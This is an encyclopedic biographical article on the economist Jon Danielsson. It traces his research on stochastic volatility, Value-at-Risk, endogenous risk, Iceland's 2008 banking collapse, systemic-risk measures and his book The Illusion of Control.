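# Jon Danielsson: economist of financial risk and director of the LSE's Systemic Risk Centre

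## Doctorate, early research and the move to the LSE, 1991 to 2007

Jon Danielsson (Jón Daníelsson in Icelandic) is an Icelandic economist who studies financial crises, the statistical models banks use to measure risk, and government rules based on those models. The Financial Markets Group's staff profile, *Jón Danielsson*, lists him as Reader in Finance at the London School of Economics (LSE) and one of the two directors of its Systemic Risk Centre. Reader is a senior British rank just below full professor, though some publishers and booksellers call him a professor.

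Systemic risk is the risk that the financial system as a whole stops working and damages the wider economy. Danielsson came to the subject from statistics. He spent the 1990s developing better ways to measure market risk, and around 2000 he began to argue that such measurements fail in crises, partly because banks and regulators act on them. His later books and his writing on artificial intelligence start from that argument.

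### Stochastic volatility

Danielsson received his doctorate in economics from Duke University in 1991. His dissertation, according to the Academic Speakers Bureau's *Jon Danielsson*, dealt with stochastic volatility. Volatility is the typical size of price movements, usually the standard deviation of daily returns, and it changes over time: markets go through calm months and turbulent ones. The standard models of the period, ARCH and GARCH, calculate today's volatility by a fixed formula from past returns. A stochastic volatility model instead gives volatility random shocks of its own. In the simplest version, where y is the day's return and σ its volatility,

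y(t) ~ N(0, σ²(t)), and log σ²(t) ~ N(ω + δ log σ²(t−1), υ²).

The first expression makes each return a draw from a normal distribution. In the second, the logarithm of the variance depends on its value the day before. The parameter δ sets how long a disturbance lasts, and υ sets how large new ones are.

Nobody observes σ, so to find the parameters that best fit the data, a statistician has to average over every path that volatility might have taken, with one unknown for each trading day. Danielsson and Richard (1993), in *Accelerated Gaussian Importance Sampler with Application to Dynamic Latent Variable Models*, did this for 2,022 daily stock returns, an integral in 2,022 dimensions. They averaged over randomly drawn volatility paths. Most paths drawn without regard to the data fit it badly and waste computation, so their method repeatedly adjusts the draws towards paths that fit well.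 With 10,000 simulations they obtained an accurate value for the integral, and the model outperformed ARCH and GARCH models that needed more parameters. Danielsson applied the technique, called simulated maximum likelihood, to stochastic volatility in a paper of his own in 1994.

He then published the program's C++ code in *Estimation of the Stochastic Volatility Models by Simulated Maximum Likelihood* (Danielsson, 1996), where he described the method as the only known one that used the exact likelihood. His sample run on the S&P 500 share index took eight minutes and 39 seconds and gave an estimate of 0.961 for δ, which means that a shock to log variance loses half its force in about 17 trading days. The model takes these shocks as given and leaves out traders, an omission he would later consider serious.

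### From Reykjavík to London

The 1996 paper lists Danielsson in the economics department of the University of Iceland. He finished the project at the Tinbergen Institute in Rotterdam on a European Union fellowship. By July 1997 he was affiliated with both the LSE and the University of Iceland's Institute of Economic Studies, and he had been a visitor at the University of Pennsylvania. *Jon Danielsson*, a speaker's page from the Center for Assurance Research and Engineering, dates his start at the LSE to 1997. The public biographies don't show when he took up the Icelandic post or whether he held another one straight after Duke.

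They mention his work for the Bank of Japan and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) but give no dates. His publications offer some clues. *Forecasting Extreme Financial Risk* (Danielsson and Morimoto, 2000), which compared risk models on Japanese data, appeared in the journal of the Bank of Japan's research institute, and EconPapers' *Details about Jon Danielsson* lists an IMF working paper from 2018. Neither proves that he was working for the institution at the time, and it remains uncertain which he worked for first.

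### Value-at-Risk and extreme returns

At the LSE Danielsson turned to Value-at-Risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio should have only a small, specified probability of exceeding over a given period. A bank with a one-day 1% VaR of £1 million should lose more than that on about one trading day in a hundred. Regulators usually call this "99% VaR".

From January 1998 the Basel Committee, the body of central banks and supervisors that sets international bank standards, let banks use their own value-at-risk (VaR) models to calculate the capital they had to hold against trading losses. The minimum was the ten-day 99% VaR multiplied by at least three.

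Banks mostly calculated VaR either by assuming that returns follow a normal distribution, as J. P. Morgan's widely used RiskMetrics package did, or by historical simulation, which estimates it directly from past returns. Danielsson and de Vries (1997) criticized both methods in *Value-At-Risk and Extreme Returns*. Real returns have fat tails, meaning that very large losses happen far more often than the normal distribution allows. Historical simulation avoids that error, but it depends on a handful of extreme days and gives zero probability to any loss worse than the worst in the sample.

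Their remedy came from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare events. For fat-tailed data, the probability of a loss larger than r is roughly a·r^(−α) once r is large. The tail index α can be estimated from the few dozen largest losses, and the formula then gives the probability of losses larger than any yet observed. If α is 4, a loss twice as large is 16 times rarer, whereas under the normal distribution a fall of six standard deviations is more than a million times rarer than a fall of three.

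They tested the three methods on 500 random portfolios of seven US stocks over 1,000 days between 1993 and 1996, and counted the days when the loss exceeded the forecast.

| Method | 95% VaR (50 days expected) | 99% VaR (10 expected) | 99.95% VaR (0.5 expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution | 52.45 | 16.28 | 3.55 |
| Historical simulation | 43.24 | 7.66 | 0 |
| Tail estimator | 43.14 | 8.19 | 0.59 |

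The normal method works best for everyday losses but very poorly for rare ones. The tail estimator barely improves on historical simulation at the 99% level the regulators had chosen; its advantage is in estimating rarer losses.

In *The Cost of Conservatism*, Danielsson, Hartmann and de Vries (1998) argued that the multiplier of three was too conservative. Even banks with excellent models had to apply it, so they had little reason to improve them. The economists proposed a lower fixed multiplier with heavier penalties for models that performed badly. This proposal looks surprising beside Danielsson's later work, but he still thought then that better statistics could make model-based regulation work.

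### "The Emperor has no Clothes"

Two years later he had changed his mind. The LSE's Financial Markets Group issued the first version of *The Emperor has no Clothes* (2000) that October. A revision followed in September 2001. The published article, *The Emperor has no clothes* (2002), won the *Journal of Banking and Finance* award for the best paper of its year.

Danielsson based part of his case on a survey of standard models, which he reported in the 2001 text of *The Emperor has no Clothes*. The survey covered shares, bonds, currencies and commodities, with about 2,500 daily forecasts for each series. He scored the models by the violation ratio, the number of days on which losses exceeded VaR divided by the number expected. A perfect model scores 1, and he regarded anything from 0.8 to 1.2 as acceptable. The normal models' ratios ranged from 0.37 to 2.18. Every method overstated the risk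 of bonds and understated that of Microsoft shares. The normal model did best at the 95% level and extreme value theory did best at 99.9%.

The forecasts were also volatile. Daily returns on the S&P 500 had a standard deviation of 0.9%, and one set of VaR forecasts for the index had a standard deviation of 0.7%. A bank that tied its traders' limits to these forecasts would have to keep changing the limits. Danielsson accepted that a skilled risk manager could build a much better model for a particular portfolio than the off-the-shelf ones he had tested, but he doubted that this would help with the single figure a bank reports to its regulator, which has to combine all its positions.

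He also objected to what VaR measures. A 99% VaR is the loss exceeded only on the worst 1% of days, and it doesn't measure how large the losses on those days are. Banks can manipulate it with trades that push losses just past the threshold. He argued that an event that happens two or three times a year has little bearing on bankruptcies or systemic failures. He also pointed out that the VaR of two positions together can exceed the sum of their separate VaRs, which contradicts the usual idea that diversification reduces risk. He reconsidered this last objection in a 2005 paper subtitled "the Case for Value-at-Risk".

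Danielsson's deeper argument was that risk forecasts can change the behaviour they are meant to predict. He wrote that risk modellers work like meteorologists, who can forecast the weather without affecting it. This approach is harmless while many different investors buy and sell for their own reasons and their actions roughly cancel out. In a crisis people start to act alike, partly because higher risk readings prompt them all to sell, so data from calm years are of little use in predicting what follows. He tied the point to Goodhart's law, the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that a statistical relationship breaks down once policymakers rely on it, and added a corollary: "A risk model breaks down when used for regulatory purposes."

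His evidence came from the crises of 1987 and 1998. In the 1987 stock market crash, many institutions were following portfolio insurance, a strategy of selling futures contracts as prices fell to cap their losses. When they all tried to sell together, the futures market stopped working properly. After Russia's default in 1998, volatility in some assets rose from 16 to 40 and breached risk limits at many banks, which then sold the same assets. The cases fit the theory, though they do not show how much of the damage came from regulation. Danielsson noted that regulation played no direct role in 1987, when institutions following similar strategies were enough to disrupt the market.

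### Endogenous risk and forced sales

Danielsson developed the mechanism with two LSE colleagues, Hyun Song Shin and Jean-Pierre Zigrand. They distinguished endogenous risk, which market participants create by reacting to one another and to prices, from shocks that reach the financial system from outside. In his 2009 column *The myth of the riskometer*, Danielsson traced the term "endogenous risk" to a 2003 paper he wrote with Shin.

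A simple calculation shows how a VaR limit can produce it. If returns are normal, a loss larger than 2.33 standard deviations occurs 1% of the time, so

1% VaR = 2.33 × daily volatility × position.

Suppose a bank holds £100 million of shares with a daily volatility of 1%. Its VaR is £2.33 million, which is also its limit. Bad news then raises volatility to 2%, doubling the VaR to £4.66 million, and the bank can return to its limit only by cutting the position to £50 million. If twenty similar banks do the same, they put £1 billion of shares up for sale within a short time, while the usual buyers face limits of their own. Prices fall and volatility rises again. At 2.5%, the permitted position is £40 million, and each bank has to sell another £10 million.

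Every bank in the example has obeyed its rule and reduced its own risk, which is the aim of microprudential regulation. But the limit has made the whole system, which macroprudential regulation is meant to protect, less safe.

The economists modelled the idea in a simulated market whose investors differ in their tolerance for risk. Without regulation, the bolder investors buy when the cautious ones sell, which cushions the fall in prices. A VaR rule restricts the bolder investors most, because they hold the most risk, and so removes these buyers. In the simulations, prices and liquidity (the ease of selling without moving the price) were lower under the rule, and shocks had larger and longer effects. The market sometimes collapsed when an unregulated one would have survived.

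The simulations show that the spiral can happen, but not how often a real VaR rule would cause it, which depends on how much buying power the rule doesn't cover. Danielsson and Zigrand concluded that unregulated institutions such as hedge funds are essential for preventing systemic crises. The events of 1998 only partly support that conclusion. In October of that year, the dollar fell from 131 to 112 yen in two days as investors, including both banks and hedge funds, all tried to get out of trades in which they had borrowed yen to buy dollar assets.

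### The response to Basel II

In 2001 the Basel Committee asked for comments on Basel II, a plan to extend model-based capital rules from trading losses to loans and to operational risk, such as fraud or broken systems. After a conference at the LSE that May, Danielsson, Embrechts and five other economists and risk specialists replied with *An Academic Response to Basel II* (2001). They welcomed the attempt to match capital more closely to risk. But they ended their introduction with "Reconsider before it is too late," because they argued that the plan would make crises more likely.

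Much of the response restated the case against VaR. Danielsson and his co-authors also thought that credit rating agencies were too inconsistent for regulators to rely on, and that banks had too little data to model operational risk at all. They were sceptical even of disclosure, which is usually uncontroversial, because if regulators publish the banks' combined positions, every bank learns the same thing at once and may react in the same way.

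They worried most about procyclicality, the tendency of rules or behaviour to amplify booms and busts. In good years few borrowers default, so measured risk and required capital are low and banks can lend more. In a recession, required capital rises under the same formula just when banks have losses to absorb, so they cut lending.

The case for such rules was respectable. Under the first Basel accord, capital requirements for loans took little account of how risky a borrower was, and an IMF article (2008) described Basel II as a significant and necessary improvement for that reason. Taylor and Goodhart (2004), in *Procyclicality and volatility in the financial system*, described a trade-off in which better assessment of individual banks might lead to larger swings in the economy. Goodhart had signed the 2001 response. The risk manager Jan-Peter Onstwedder later put a practical defence to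 Danielsson in a comment on VoxEU, a site for economists' columns. Onstwedder knew the faults of models based on the past, but he still needed something "practical, objective, and understandable" for setting limits, and he asked the critics for an alternative.

Danielsson answered that a bank may find VaR helpful for running its own trading desks, where its staff know the model's weaknesses, but that once a regulator imposes the measure on every bank, their responses converge. Greater sensitivity to risk, he argued, only makes them converge faster. He said regulators should have to show that their rules do not deepen crises. As alternatives, he suggested capital requirements that vary with the state of the economy, or arrangements under which banks insure one another, but he did not work out either in the paper.

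The Basel Committee published the new framework in June 2004 and issued the final version two years later, with banks' internal models still at its centre.

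## The 2008 crisis, two textbooks and the Systemic Risk Centre

The financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 gave Danielsson's argument a much larger audience. The Systemic Risk Centre (2024) recounts in a history of its first decade that, a few years before the crisis, a journal referee rejected one of his papers on systemic crises as irrelevant because "the problem of crises has been solved." By 2009, according to the same history, academics, banks and regulators had all begun to discuss endogenous risk seriously.

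Danielsson and his co-authors warned about herd behaviour and credit ratings in their 2001 response to Basel II, but they did not predict a collapse in American mortgage lending. Zigrand is therefore too generous when he says in the history that the response described exactly what happened six years later. Danielsson's own explanation for the resemblance was "absolute brilliance or dumb luck". Basel II itself can have done little to cause the crisis, which began in 2007, because most countries adopted it only in 2008.

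### "Blame the models"

Supervisors reacted to the crisis by asking banks for more risk calculations. In *Blame the Models*, Daníelsson (2008) argued that the existing calculations were less reliable than their users believed. He took one of the easiest tasks in the field, calculating the one-day 99% value-at-risk (VaR) of $1,000 invested in IBM shares on 1 May 2008, and applied five standard methods to one, four and ten years of past prices.

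| Data used | Historical simulation | Moving window | Exponentially weighted average | Normal GARCH | Fat-tailed GARCH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $22.8 | $24.7 | $21.3 | $25.5 | $27.6 |
| 4 years | $17.7 | $18.8 | $21.3 | $23.4 | $20.6 |
| 10 years | $29.9 | $32.6 | $21.3 | $24.0 | $22.9 |

The highest figure is 1.8 times the lowest, and much of the gap comes from the choice of sample. The moving window weights every past day equally, so its estimate rises from $18.8 to $32.6 when the data go back to the turbulent markets around 2000. The exponentially weighted average puts so little weight on old prices that the length of the sample makes no difference. Daníelsson saw no satisfactory way to choose between the methods, because a proper test needs at least five years of data and the market may have changed by then.

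Risk is harder to measure for most portfolios than for one heavily traded share. A bank also has to estimate how its assets move together, and those correlations can change abruptly in a crisis. Danielsson concluded that a single VaR for a large bank was "essentially just random".

Mortgage securities were harder still. Daníelsson cited one backed by 2,393 mortgages with a face value of $413 million. The rating agency Moody's gave one analyst one day to process the credit data and did not check the loan applications. The security went into a larger bundle of debt, on which the expected loss later rose from 2% to 27%. Many of the data samples behind such ratings contained no recession. In good years people default for private reasons, such as illness or divorce, so a bundle of many mortgages looks safe, but in a recession many borrowers default at the same time.

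He objected most to official demands for figures such as the annual loss a bank should exceed once in a thousand years. A computer can produce the number, but nobody has the data to check it. He also thought the banks with the best managers were surviving the crisis best. The finance blogger Yves Smith, introducing a version of the article in Naked Capitalism's *Blame the Models* (2008), agreed that management mattered more than models. Neither supported the claim by comparing well-managed banks with badly managed ones. The IBM exercise covered only one share on one day, a weakness Danielsson returned to eight years later.

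### Iceland

Iceland's three large banks, Kaupthing, Landsbanki and Glitnir, failed in October 2008. Danielsson (2008) gave two main causes in *The first casualty of the crisis*, a VoxEU column of 12 November.

The first was monetary policy. Iceland's central bank tried to lower inflation with interest rates that at times exceeded 15%. Icelanders avoided these rates by borrowing in foreign currencies. Foreign investors bought krona assets to earn the high rates, a strategy known as the carry trade. The inflow pushed up the krona and made Icelanders feel richer. They spent more, inflation stayed high, and the central bank raised rates again.

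The second cause was the size of the banks, which held foreign assets worth about ten times Iceland's annual output. Lenders may stay with a troubled bank if they trust the state to support it, but nobody could expect Iceland to support banks so much larger than its economy. Danielsson described such banks as "too big to save". Each lender therefore had a reason to leave before the others.

At that point he still believed that the Icelandic banks had been better capitalised than many European ones. He soon became more critical, and in *The Collapse of a Country* (2009) he and Gylfi Zoega suspected that the banks would have failed even without a global crisis. Iceland's parliament had set up a commission to investigate the collapse, which reported in April 2010. One of its three members, the economist Sigridur Benediktsdottir, then joined Danielsson and Zoega to write a fuller account for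 the journal *Economic Policy*.

In *Lessons from a collapse of a financial system*, Benediktsdottir, Danielsson and Zoega (2011) began their account of Iceland's crisis with the privatisation of its state banks around the turn of the century. The government sold Landsbanki and Bunadarbanki to people with ties to the two ruling parties, and Bunadarbanki later became part of Kaupthing. The buyers of each bank borrowed much of the price from the other bank. The banking system's assets then grew from 174% of GDP at the end of 2003 to 744% four years later. Foreigners lent to the banks at low interest rates because rating agencies assumed that the state would back them. In August 2008 the financial supervisor had 47 employees, while the three banks had about 8,400.

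Capital is the owners' money that should absorb a bank's losses. The Icelandic banks reported high capital ratios, but they had lent people money to buy bank shares and accepted the same shares as security. If a bank lends a shell company €100 million to buy the bank's new shares, its reported capital rises by that amount, and under an 8% capital rule it can support another €1.25 billion of assets. But if the bank then gets into trouble, the shares lose their value and the company can't repay, so the new capital disappears just when the bank needs it. Benediktsdottir and colleagues reported in the paper that the banks themselves carried the risk of about half of their core capital, and of 70% when the shares they financed for one another were counted.

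The central bank could print kronur but not the euros and pounds that the banks owed, and its reserves covered only about 8% of the country's short-term foreign debt. It also lent to each bank against bonds issued by the other two, which Icelanders nicknamed "love letters". Since the failure of one bank would almost certainly bring down the rest, these bonds were nearly worthless as security. The collapse bankrupted the central bank, and the government had to give it €1.2 billion. The first independent valuers recommended writing down the three banks' assets by 62%, and the economists concluded that the banks had probably been insolvent before the run on them began.

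The findings on capital are based on the commission's investigation, which used internal bank emails and loan records. The economists were less sure why the authorities did so little. They suggested that officials may have gambled on the banks' survival because foreigners would bear much of the loss, but called this speculative. Danielsson's forecast in the column that the economy would shrink by about 15% proved too gloomy. The later paper recorded a fall of 6.8% in 2009 and put the fall for 2010 at 3%. The decline was smaller than he expected partly because the weak krona cut imports and helped exporters.

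Iceland only partly fits his earlier theory. The spiral of interest rates and foreign borrowing is a clear case of endogenous risk, and the supervisor trusted a capital ratio that carried very little information. But VaR limits play no role in the account. Ordinary supervision might have caught much of the trouble if the supervisor had had the software to track the banks' loans to their owners.

### The two textbooks

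Danielsson published two textbooks in these years and, according to his Financial Markets Group profile, teaches LSE courses on the subjects of both. *Financial Risk Forecasting* (Wiley, 2011) is a practical textbook on market risk. It covers volatility models for single assets and portfolios, then risk measures and ways of testing them, and ends with extreme value theory and endogenous risk. It includes R and Matlab code for the calculations.

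Beside VaR the book teaches expected shortfall, the average loss on the days when losses exceed VaR:

ES = E[loss | loss > VaR].

Expected shortfall meets one of Danielsson's old objections to VaR, which is that VaR leaves out the size of the worst losses. Under a normal distribution, the 1% VaR is 2.33 standard deviations and the expected shortfall is 2.67, about 15% more. With fat tails the gap is wider. Expected shortfall is then α/(α−1) times VaR, where α is the tail index, so it is a third larger if α is 4. But expected shortfall is harder to check than VaR, because it averages a handful of extreme losses. Danielsson had written in "Blame the models" that it was a mistake to believe such measures should replace VaR. The Basel Committee nevertheless chose expected shortfall for its new market-risk rules in 2016.

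Backtesting means comparing past forecasts with what happened next. A correct 1% VaR model should fail on an average of 2.5 days in a 250-day trading year, but the count varies by chance. If the days are independent, a correct model has an 11% probability of five or more failures. A bad model that fails 2% of the time has a 44% probability of four or fewer. One year of data can't reliably distinguish the two models, so Danielsson asked for much longer samples.

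*Global Financial Systems: Stability and Risk* (Pearson, 2013) is a textbook on the economics of crises and the rules meant to prevent them. Its subjects include the Great Depression, bank runs, currency crises, central banking, bailouts and the Basel accords. Danielsson still revises the lecture slides that accompany the book, and the 2026 set has a chapter on artificial intelligence.

### The Systemic Risk Centre

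In 2012 LSE staff persuaded Danielsson and Zigrand to apply to the Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC), Britain's public funder of social science, for money to set up a centre. The ESRC granted £3,757,475 and the LSE raised the total to £5 million, which was to last until October 2017. The Systemic Risk Centre opened within the Financial Markets Group on 16 January 2013, with Danielsson and Zigrand as directors. Three economists from other universities, Hyun Song Shin, Douglas Gale and Guillaume Plantin, joined as founding partners.

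In LSE's launch statement, Danielsson said there would be another crisis and that nobody would be able to predict it. He hoped the centre could work out how to make the financial system more resilient. The programme brought in lawyers, political scientists and computer scientists. University College London, its co-host, was to run trading algorithms in a simulated market to see how they affected one another. The data company Markit supplied prices for products not traded on exchanges.

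The Systemic Risk Centre also lists the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, the European Central Bank and the central banks of Iceland, Luxembourg and France as founding partners. The ecologist Robert May was the first chair of its advisory board. Another board member, Yves Mersch, had met Danielsson through discussions of the Icelandic crisis. Benediktsdottir and colleagues reported that Mersch was governor of Luxembourg's central bank in 2008 and objected angrily when the Icelandic banks borrowed euros from the European Central Bank against bonds issued by their own shell companies.

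The first ESRC grant was ES/K002309/1, and the centre credits two more, ES/R009724/1 and ES/Y010612/1. After a review in December 2017, the council gave the centre transition funding for another five years. According to the Financial Markets Group, only eight centres received it, three of them at the LSE. In February 2024 the council awarded the centre "legacy" status for five more years, as the group announced in *Systemic Risk Centre awarded ESRC Legacy Centre Status*. Legacy status lets a centre keep the council's branding and brings some money, though probably far less than the original grant, since an earlier group of five centres received £100,000 each, according to Research Professional News.

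In its 2024 history, the centre listed 17 co-investigators, 22 research staff and ten doctoral students from its first decade. Its discussion papers were numbered up to 125 by 2023, and LSE Research Online, the school's repository, has 300 items under the centre's name. Danielsson and Zigrand still direct the centre. Its conferences are now part of a wider Financial Markets Group programme, which Zigrand runs with Martin Oehmke.

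### Can anyone measure systemic risk?

Before 2008, supervisors mostly looked at banks one at a time. Afterwards they wanted to know which banks endangered the whole system, and economists offered them measures calculated from share prices. Danielsson examined these measures in two 2016 papers with Marcela Valenzuela, Ilknur Zer and Kevin James, an economist at the Financial Conduct Authority.

*Model Risk of Risk Models* extends the IBM exercise to the shares of US financial companies over several decades. Model risk is the risk of harm from relying on a wrong model, and it shows up when reasonable models produce very different forecasts. The four economists ran six common models on the same data and divided the highest forecast by the lowest. A ratio of 1 means that the forecasts are identical, and the IBM figures give 1.8. The ratio was low in calm periods, when the choice of model hardly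 mattered, and rose sharply in crises. Models that put most weight on recent days react to a shock at once, while those that average over years take much longer.

The models can also all be wrong at the same time. Danielsson said in slides for the Financial Markets Group that they tend to understate risk before a crisis and overstate it afterwards. VoxEU's *Model risk and the implications for risk management, macroprudential policy* recommends that regulators formally analyse model risk when they design rules.

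In 2013, European and international regulators considered making all banks use similar models, after finding that banks' models gave different results for the same risks. Danielsson called the idea "plainly wrong". His objection is consistent with his criticism of models for disagreeing. A regulator can't trust any single figure when models disagree, but forcing them to agree would leave the figure just as doubtful and push all banks to buy and sell at the same time.

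The second paper, *Can We Prove a Bank Guilty of Creating Systemic Risk? A Minority Report*, takes its subtitle from a film in which the police arrest people for crimes they have not yet committed. A regulator who makes a bank hold extra capital because it might cause a crisis is also penalising it for something it has not done. The paper is about whether measures such as CoVaR and SRISK are reliable enough to justify that penalty.

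CoVaR is the VaR of the whole financial system when a particular bank is in distress. Economists subtract the system's VaR when the same bank is in its normal state, and the difference is the bank's estimated contribution to systemic risk. SRISK estimates how much capital a bank would lack after a severe fall in the stock market:

SRISK = k × debt − (1 − k) × equity × (1 − F),

where k is the required capital ratio and F is the share of its market value that the bank would lose. Take a bank with £90 billion of debt, £10 billion of equity and a required ratio of 8%. If F is 50%, the shortfall is £2.6 billion. If F is 30%, it is only £0.76 billion. The result depends heavily on F, which the regulator has to estimate with a statistical model.

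Danielsson and his co-authors compared the cost of using such a measure to target banks with the cost of imposing high capital requirements on all of them. According to the Systemic Risk Centre's summary, targeting costs society less only if the measure is more than 75% reliable, and the models they tested were far less reliable than that.

The main obstacle is that crises are rare. The centre calculated from an IMF database that a typical OECD country has a systemic crisis once in 43 years, and Britain once in 18. The worst 1% of trading days over 43 years amounts to about 107 days out of 10,750, but they include only one crisis. Economists therefore have to estimate the measures from ordinary bad days and assume that banks and markets behave the same way in a crisis, an assumption Danielsson had attacked since 2000.

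The rarity of crises also means that even a fairly accurate indicator would give mostly false alarms. Suppose an indicator is right 90% of the time, both in years when a crisis begins and in all others. Over 430 years with ten crises, it would predict nine of them but give 42 false warnings, so fewer than one warning in five would be correct.

The inventors of these measures have a reasonable defence. Tobias Adrian and Markus Brunnermeier, who devised CoVaR, knew that market prices look calm before a crisis, so they built a forward-looking version from features such as a bank's size and borrowing. They found that its value at the end of 2006 would have predicted more than a third of the CoVaR contributions observed during the crisis. Christian Brownlees and Robert Engle found that SRISK ranked Lehman Brothers, Bear Stearns and Fannie Mae among the most dangerous institutions in early 2005.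 Prices are also available daily, long before most supervisory reports.

Although both results concern a single crisis whose outcome the researchers already knew, they suggest that the measures can rank banks usefully. A supervisor deciding which banks to inspect first can tolerate many errors, since an unnecessary inspection does little harm. Requiring one bank to hold extra capital takes much stronger evidence, and on that question Danielsson and his colleagues have the better case. The Basel Committee sets capital surcharges for the largest global banks mainly from balance-sheet indicators, such as size and links to other institutions, and does not rely on CoVaR or SRISK.

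Because crises are rare, Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer later pooled the histories of 60 countries over 211 years. In a 2018 paper, they found that long periods of unusually low volatility predicted banking crises, especially periods of five years or more, but high volatility did not. They explained the pattern with the economist Hyman Minsky's idea that people borrow more and take greater risks when markets seem safe. The finding gives regulators a possible warning sign for a whole country, but not a way to predict which bank will fail.

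## The Illusion of Control and modelsandrisk.org

The finding that calm markets precede banking crises gave Danielsson broad evidence for an idea he had until then supported mainly with theory and case histories. He made the finding part of his argument in *The Illusion of Control*, his third book, which Yale University Press published for general readers in 2022.

### Low risk, crises and growth

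Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer (2018), in *Learning from History*, matched their 60-country record of stock prices against a database of banking crises by the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff. Their sample had 259 crises. For every country and year, they calculated the volatility of monthly inflation-adjusted returns and compared it with the country's own trend, estimated only from past data, because normal volatility differs across countries and decades. They then used a logit regression, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no event, to relate the start of a crisis to volatility in the preceding years, controlling for income, inflation, government debt and political institutions.

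If volatility had averaged one percentage point further below its trend over the previous five years, the probability of a crisis was 1.01 percentage points higher. The increase was 0.64 points with a one-year average and 0.84 points with a ten-year average. These effects are large, since the average probability of a crisis in any one year ranged from 0.96% in New Zealand to 6.64% in Britain among the developed countries. The economists suggested that people need several years of calm before they change their expectations, and that after a very long calm they stop finding it unusual.

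They also tested how well low volatility separates crisis years from others. When one crisis year and one quiet year are picked at random, their model assigns the higher risk to the crisis year 76% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Low volatility is therefore a useful warning sign, but because crises are rare, it will still give many false alarms. In more recent data, lending and leverage, the ratio of a financial firm's assets to its equity, both rose above their trends after long calm periods, which supports Minsky's explanation.

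The link is modern. The economists found none before 1914, when few people owned shares and most banks were partnerships. They also found none in 24 OECD countries between 1967 and 2006, a sample with few crises.

Low risk also has benefits. In *The impact of risk cycles on business cycles*, Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer (2022) measured the effect of low risk on economic growth, using stock-market data for 73 countries from 1900 to 2016. The growth estimates cover the 55 countries that had enough other data. The *Review of Financial Studies* published the paper in 2023, as it had the first one.

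The economists assumed that investors can't observe the true level of risk and grow more confident with each calm year. Their index of this confidence, D, is zero in any year when volatility is above trend. In a year when it is below trend,

D(t) = 0.92 × D(t−1) + 0.08.

One calm year gives 0.08, five give 0.34 and ten give 0.57, so each further year adds a little less. The global index is a GDP-weighted average across countries.

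A rise of one standard deviation in the global index added 1.5% to a typical country's growth over the first two years and then took away 0.8%, a net gain of about 0.7%. A similar rise in the corresponding index of high risk reduced growth by 1.5%, with no boom beforehand. But for countries in the top tenth for credit growth, the reversal after a calm period was three times as large, and the whole cycle reduced their growth by 0.65%.

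The global index had about twice the effect of a country's own, which limits what a national authority can achieve alone. The economists tried to rule out that growth was driving their index. In one test, they kept only the part that American natural disasters, trading volumes and volatility could explain. The pattern held, but they remained cautious about cause and effect. If they are right, a policy that ended every calm period early would usually reduce growth, and the case for intervening is strongest during a credit boom.

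### The argument of the book

In *The Illusion of Control* (2022), Danielsson argued that endogenous risk is the most dangerous kind. He wrote that "risk" has a clear meaning only once someone has said what outcome they want to avoid. A trader may worry about losses this week, while somebody saving for a pension should worry about the next few decades. A central bank wants to avoid a crisis that may come once in a generation. Daily volatility is useful mainly to the trader. On his website, Danielsson gives the example of 1962, the year of the Cuban missile crisis, which he considers the riskiest year in human history. Stock-market volatility that year was an unremarkable 16.5%.

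The book's example of a misleading measure is the European Central Bank's indicator of systemic stress. According to Mike Jakeman's review in strategy+business, *Why economies crash*, the bank calculates the indicator to six decimal places, and it was close to its record low immediately before the 2008 crisis.

Danielsson mocks this kind of precision with the "riskometer", an imaginary instrument that could be dipped into the City of London like a thermometer to measure the exact level of risk. In *The illusion of control*, a magazine article about the book, Danielsson (2023) explained that nobody can build one because any estimate of an extreme loss depends partly on the modeller's assumptions. He likes a story about General Eisenhower's staff, who asked army meteorologists in May 1944 for the weather in Normandy on 6 June. The meteorologists answered that a forecast a month ahead was meaningless.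 The staff said they knew that, but needed a number for planning.

A meaningless number does more damage when every bank has to use it. If regulators limit one measurable kind of risk, banks in search of profit will take more of the kinds that the measure misses. Because they all face the same rule, they build up similar hidden exposures. The result is a monoculture, in which many institutions use the same models and data and so do the same things. In *The Illusion of Control*, a review for the Society of Professional Economists, Al Obaidi (2023) mentions Danielsson's comparison with the Gros Michel banana, which dominated world exports until a fungus swept through the plantations.

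His remedy is to encourage more varied institutions. In his 2023 slides for a webinar on *The Illusion of Control*, Danielsson contrasted buffers, the extra capital or cash that banks hold against losses, with shock absorption. Shock absorption is the whole system's capacity to cope, for example because some investors are free to buy when others have to sell.

The earlier example of twenty banks with identical VaR limits shows the difference. When volatility doubled, they had to sell £1 billion of shares. If they had first doubled their capital, and the regulator had doubled their limits in return, they could have held twice as many shares. Had they used the new limits in full, the same shock would have forced them to sell £2 billion, so the extra capital prevents forced sales only if the banks leave some of it unused. If, in the original example, ten of the twenty banks were instead pension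 funds or insurers without a VaR limit, the other ten would have to sell only £500 million, and the funds and insurers could buy those shares if they had spare cash and dared to use it.

To get this variety, Danielsson would give up the "level playing field" and regulate new kinds of firm more lightly. These include firms in financial technology and in decentralised finance, which replaces banks and brokers with software on a blockchain. He told the New Statesman that if he could pass one law, it would force regulators to license innovative firms quickly. He expects established banks to object, because the high fixed cost of complying with the current rules keeps competitors out.

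There is much less evidence for the remedy than for the diagnosis. Neither of the two historical studies compares countries with more and less diverse institutions, and one of the book's own cases counts against the remedy. Leendert Pieter de Neufville, a young Dutchman who founded a bank in Amsterdam in 1751, lent heavily to Prussia during the Seven Years' War against stocks of wheat and oats. When the war ended in 1763, grain prices fell and his creditors grew alarmed. He had to sell his stocks, which pushed prices down further, and his failure spread to banks in Hamburg and Berlin. Danielsson blames this crisis on shadow banking and on instruments that hid risk, but de Neufville was the sort of innovative newcomer that lighter rules would attract.

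### Reviews

Martin Wolf included the book in the Financial Times list of the best economics books of 2022, according to the Financial Markets Group's collection of press coverage. Barry Eichengreen called it "exceptionally provocative and original" in a Foreign Affairs review quoted in The Capital Spectator's *Book Bits* (2022). Jakeman thought the attack on risk measurement was the most persuasive part. He was surprised that, after such a thorough account of why regulation fails, Danielsson was confident that diversity would reduce the number of crises.

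The most substantial criticism came from Quinn (2023), in *Book review*, who otherwise thought the book exceptional. Danielsson assumes that banks will always want more risk than regulators allow. Quinn replied that most modern banks are limited companies, whose owners can lose only what they have invested, and that some periods when bankers faced different incentives had very few systemic crises. The 2018 study gives Quinn a little support, since it found no link between calm markets and crises in the age of banking partnerships, but stock markets were also much less important then.

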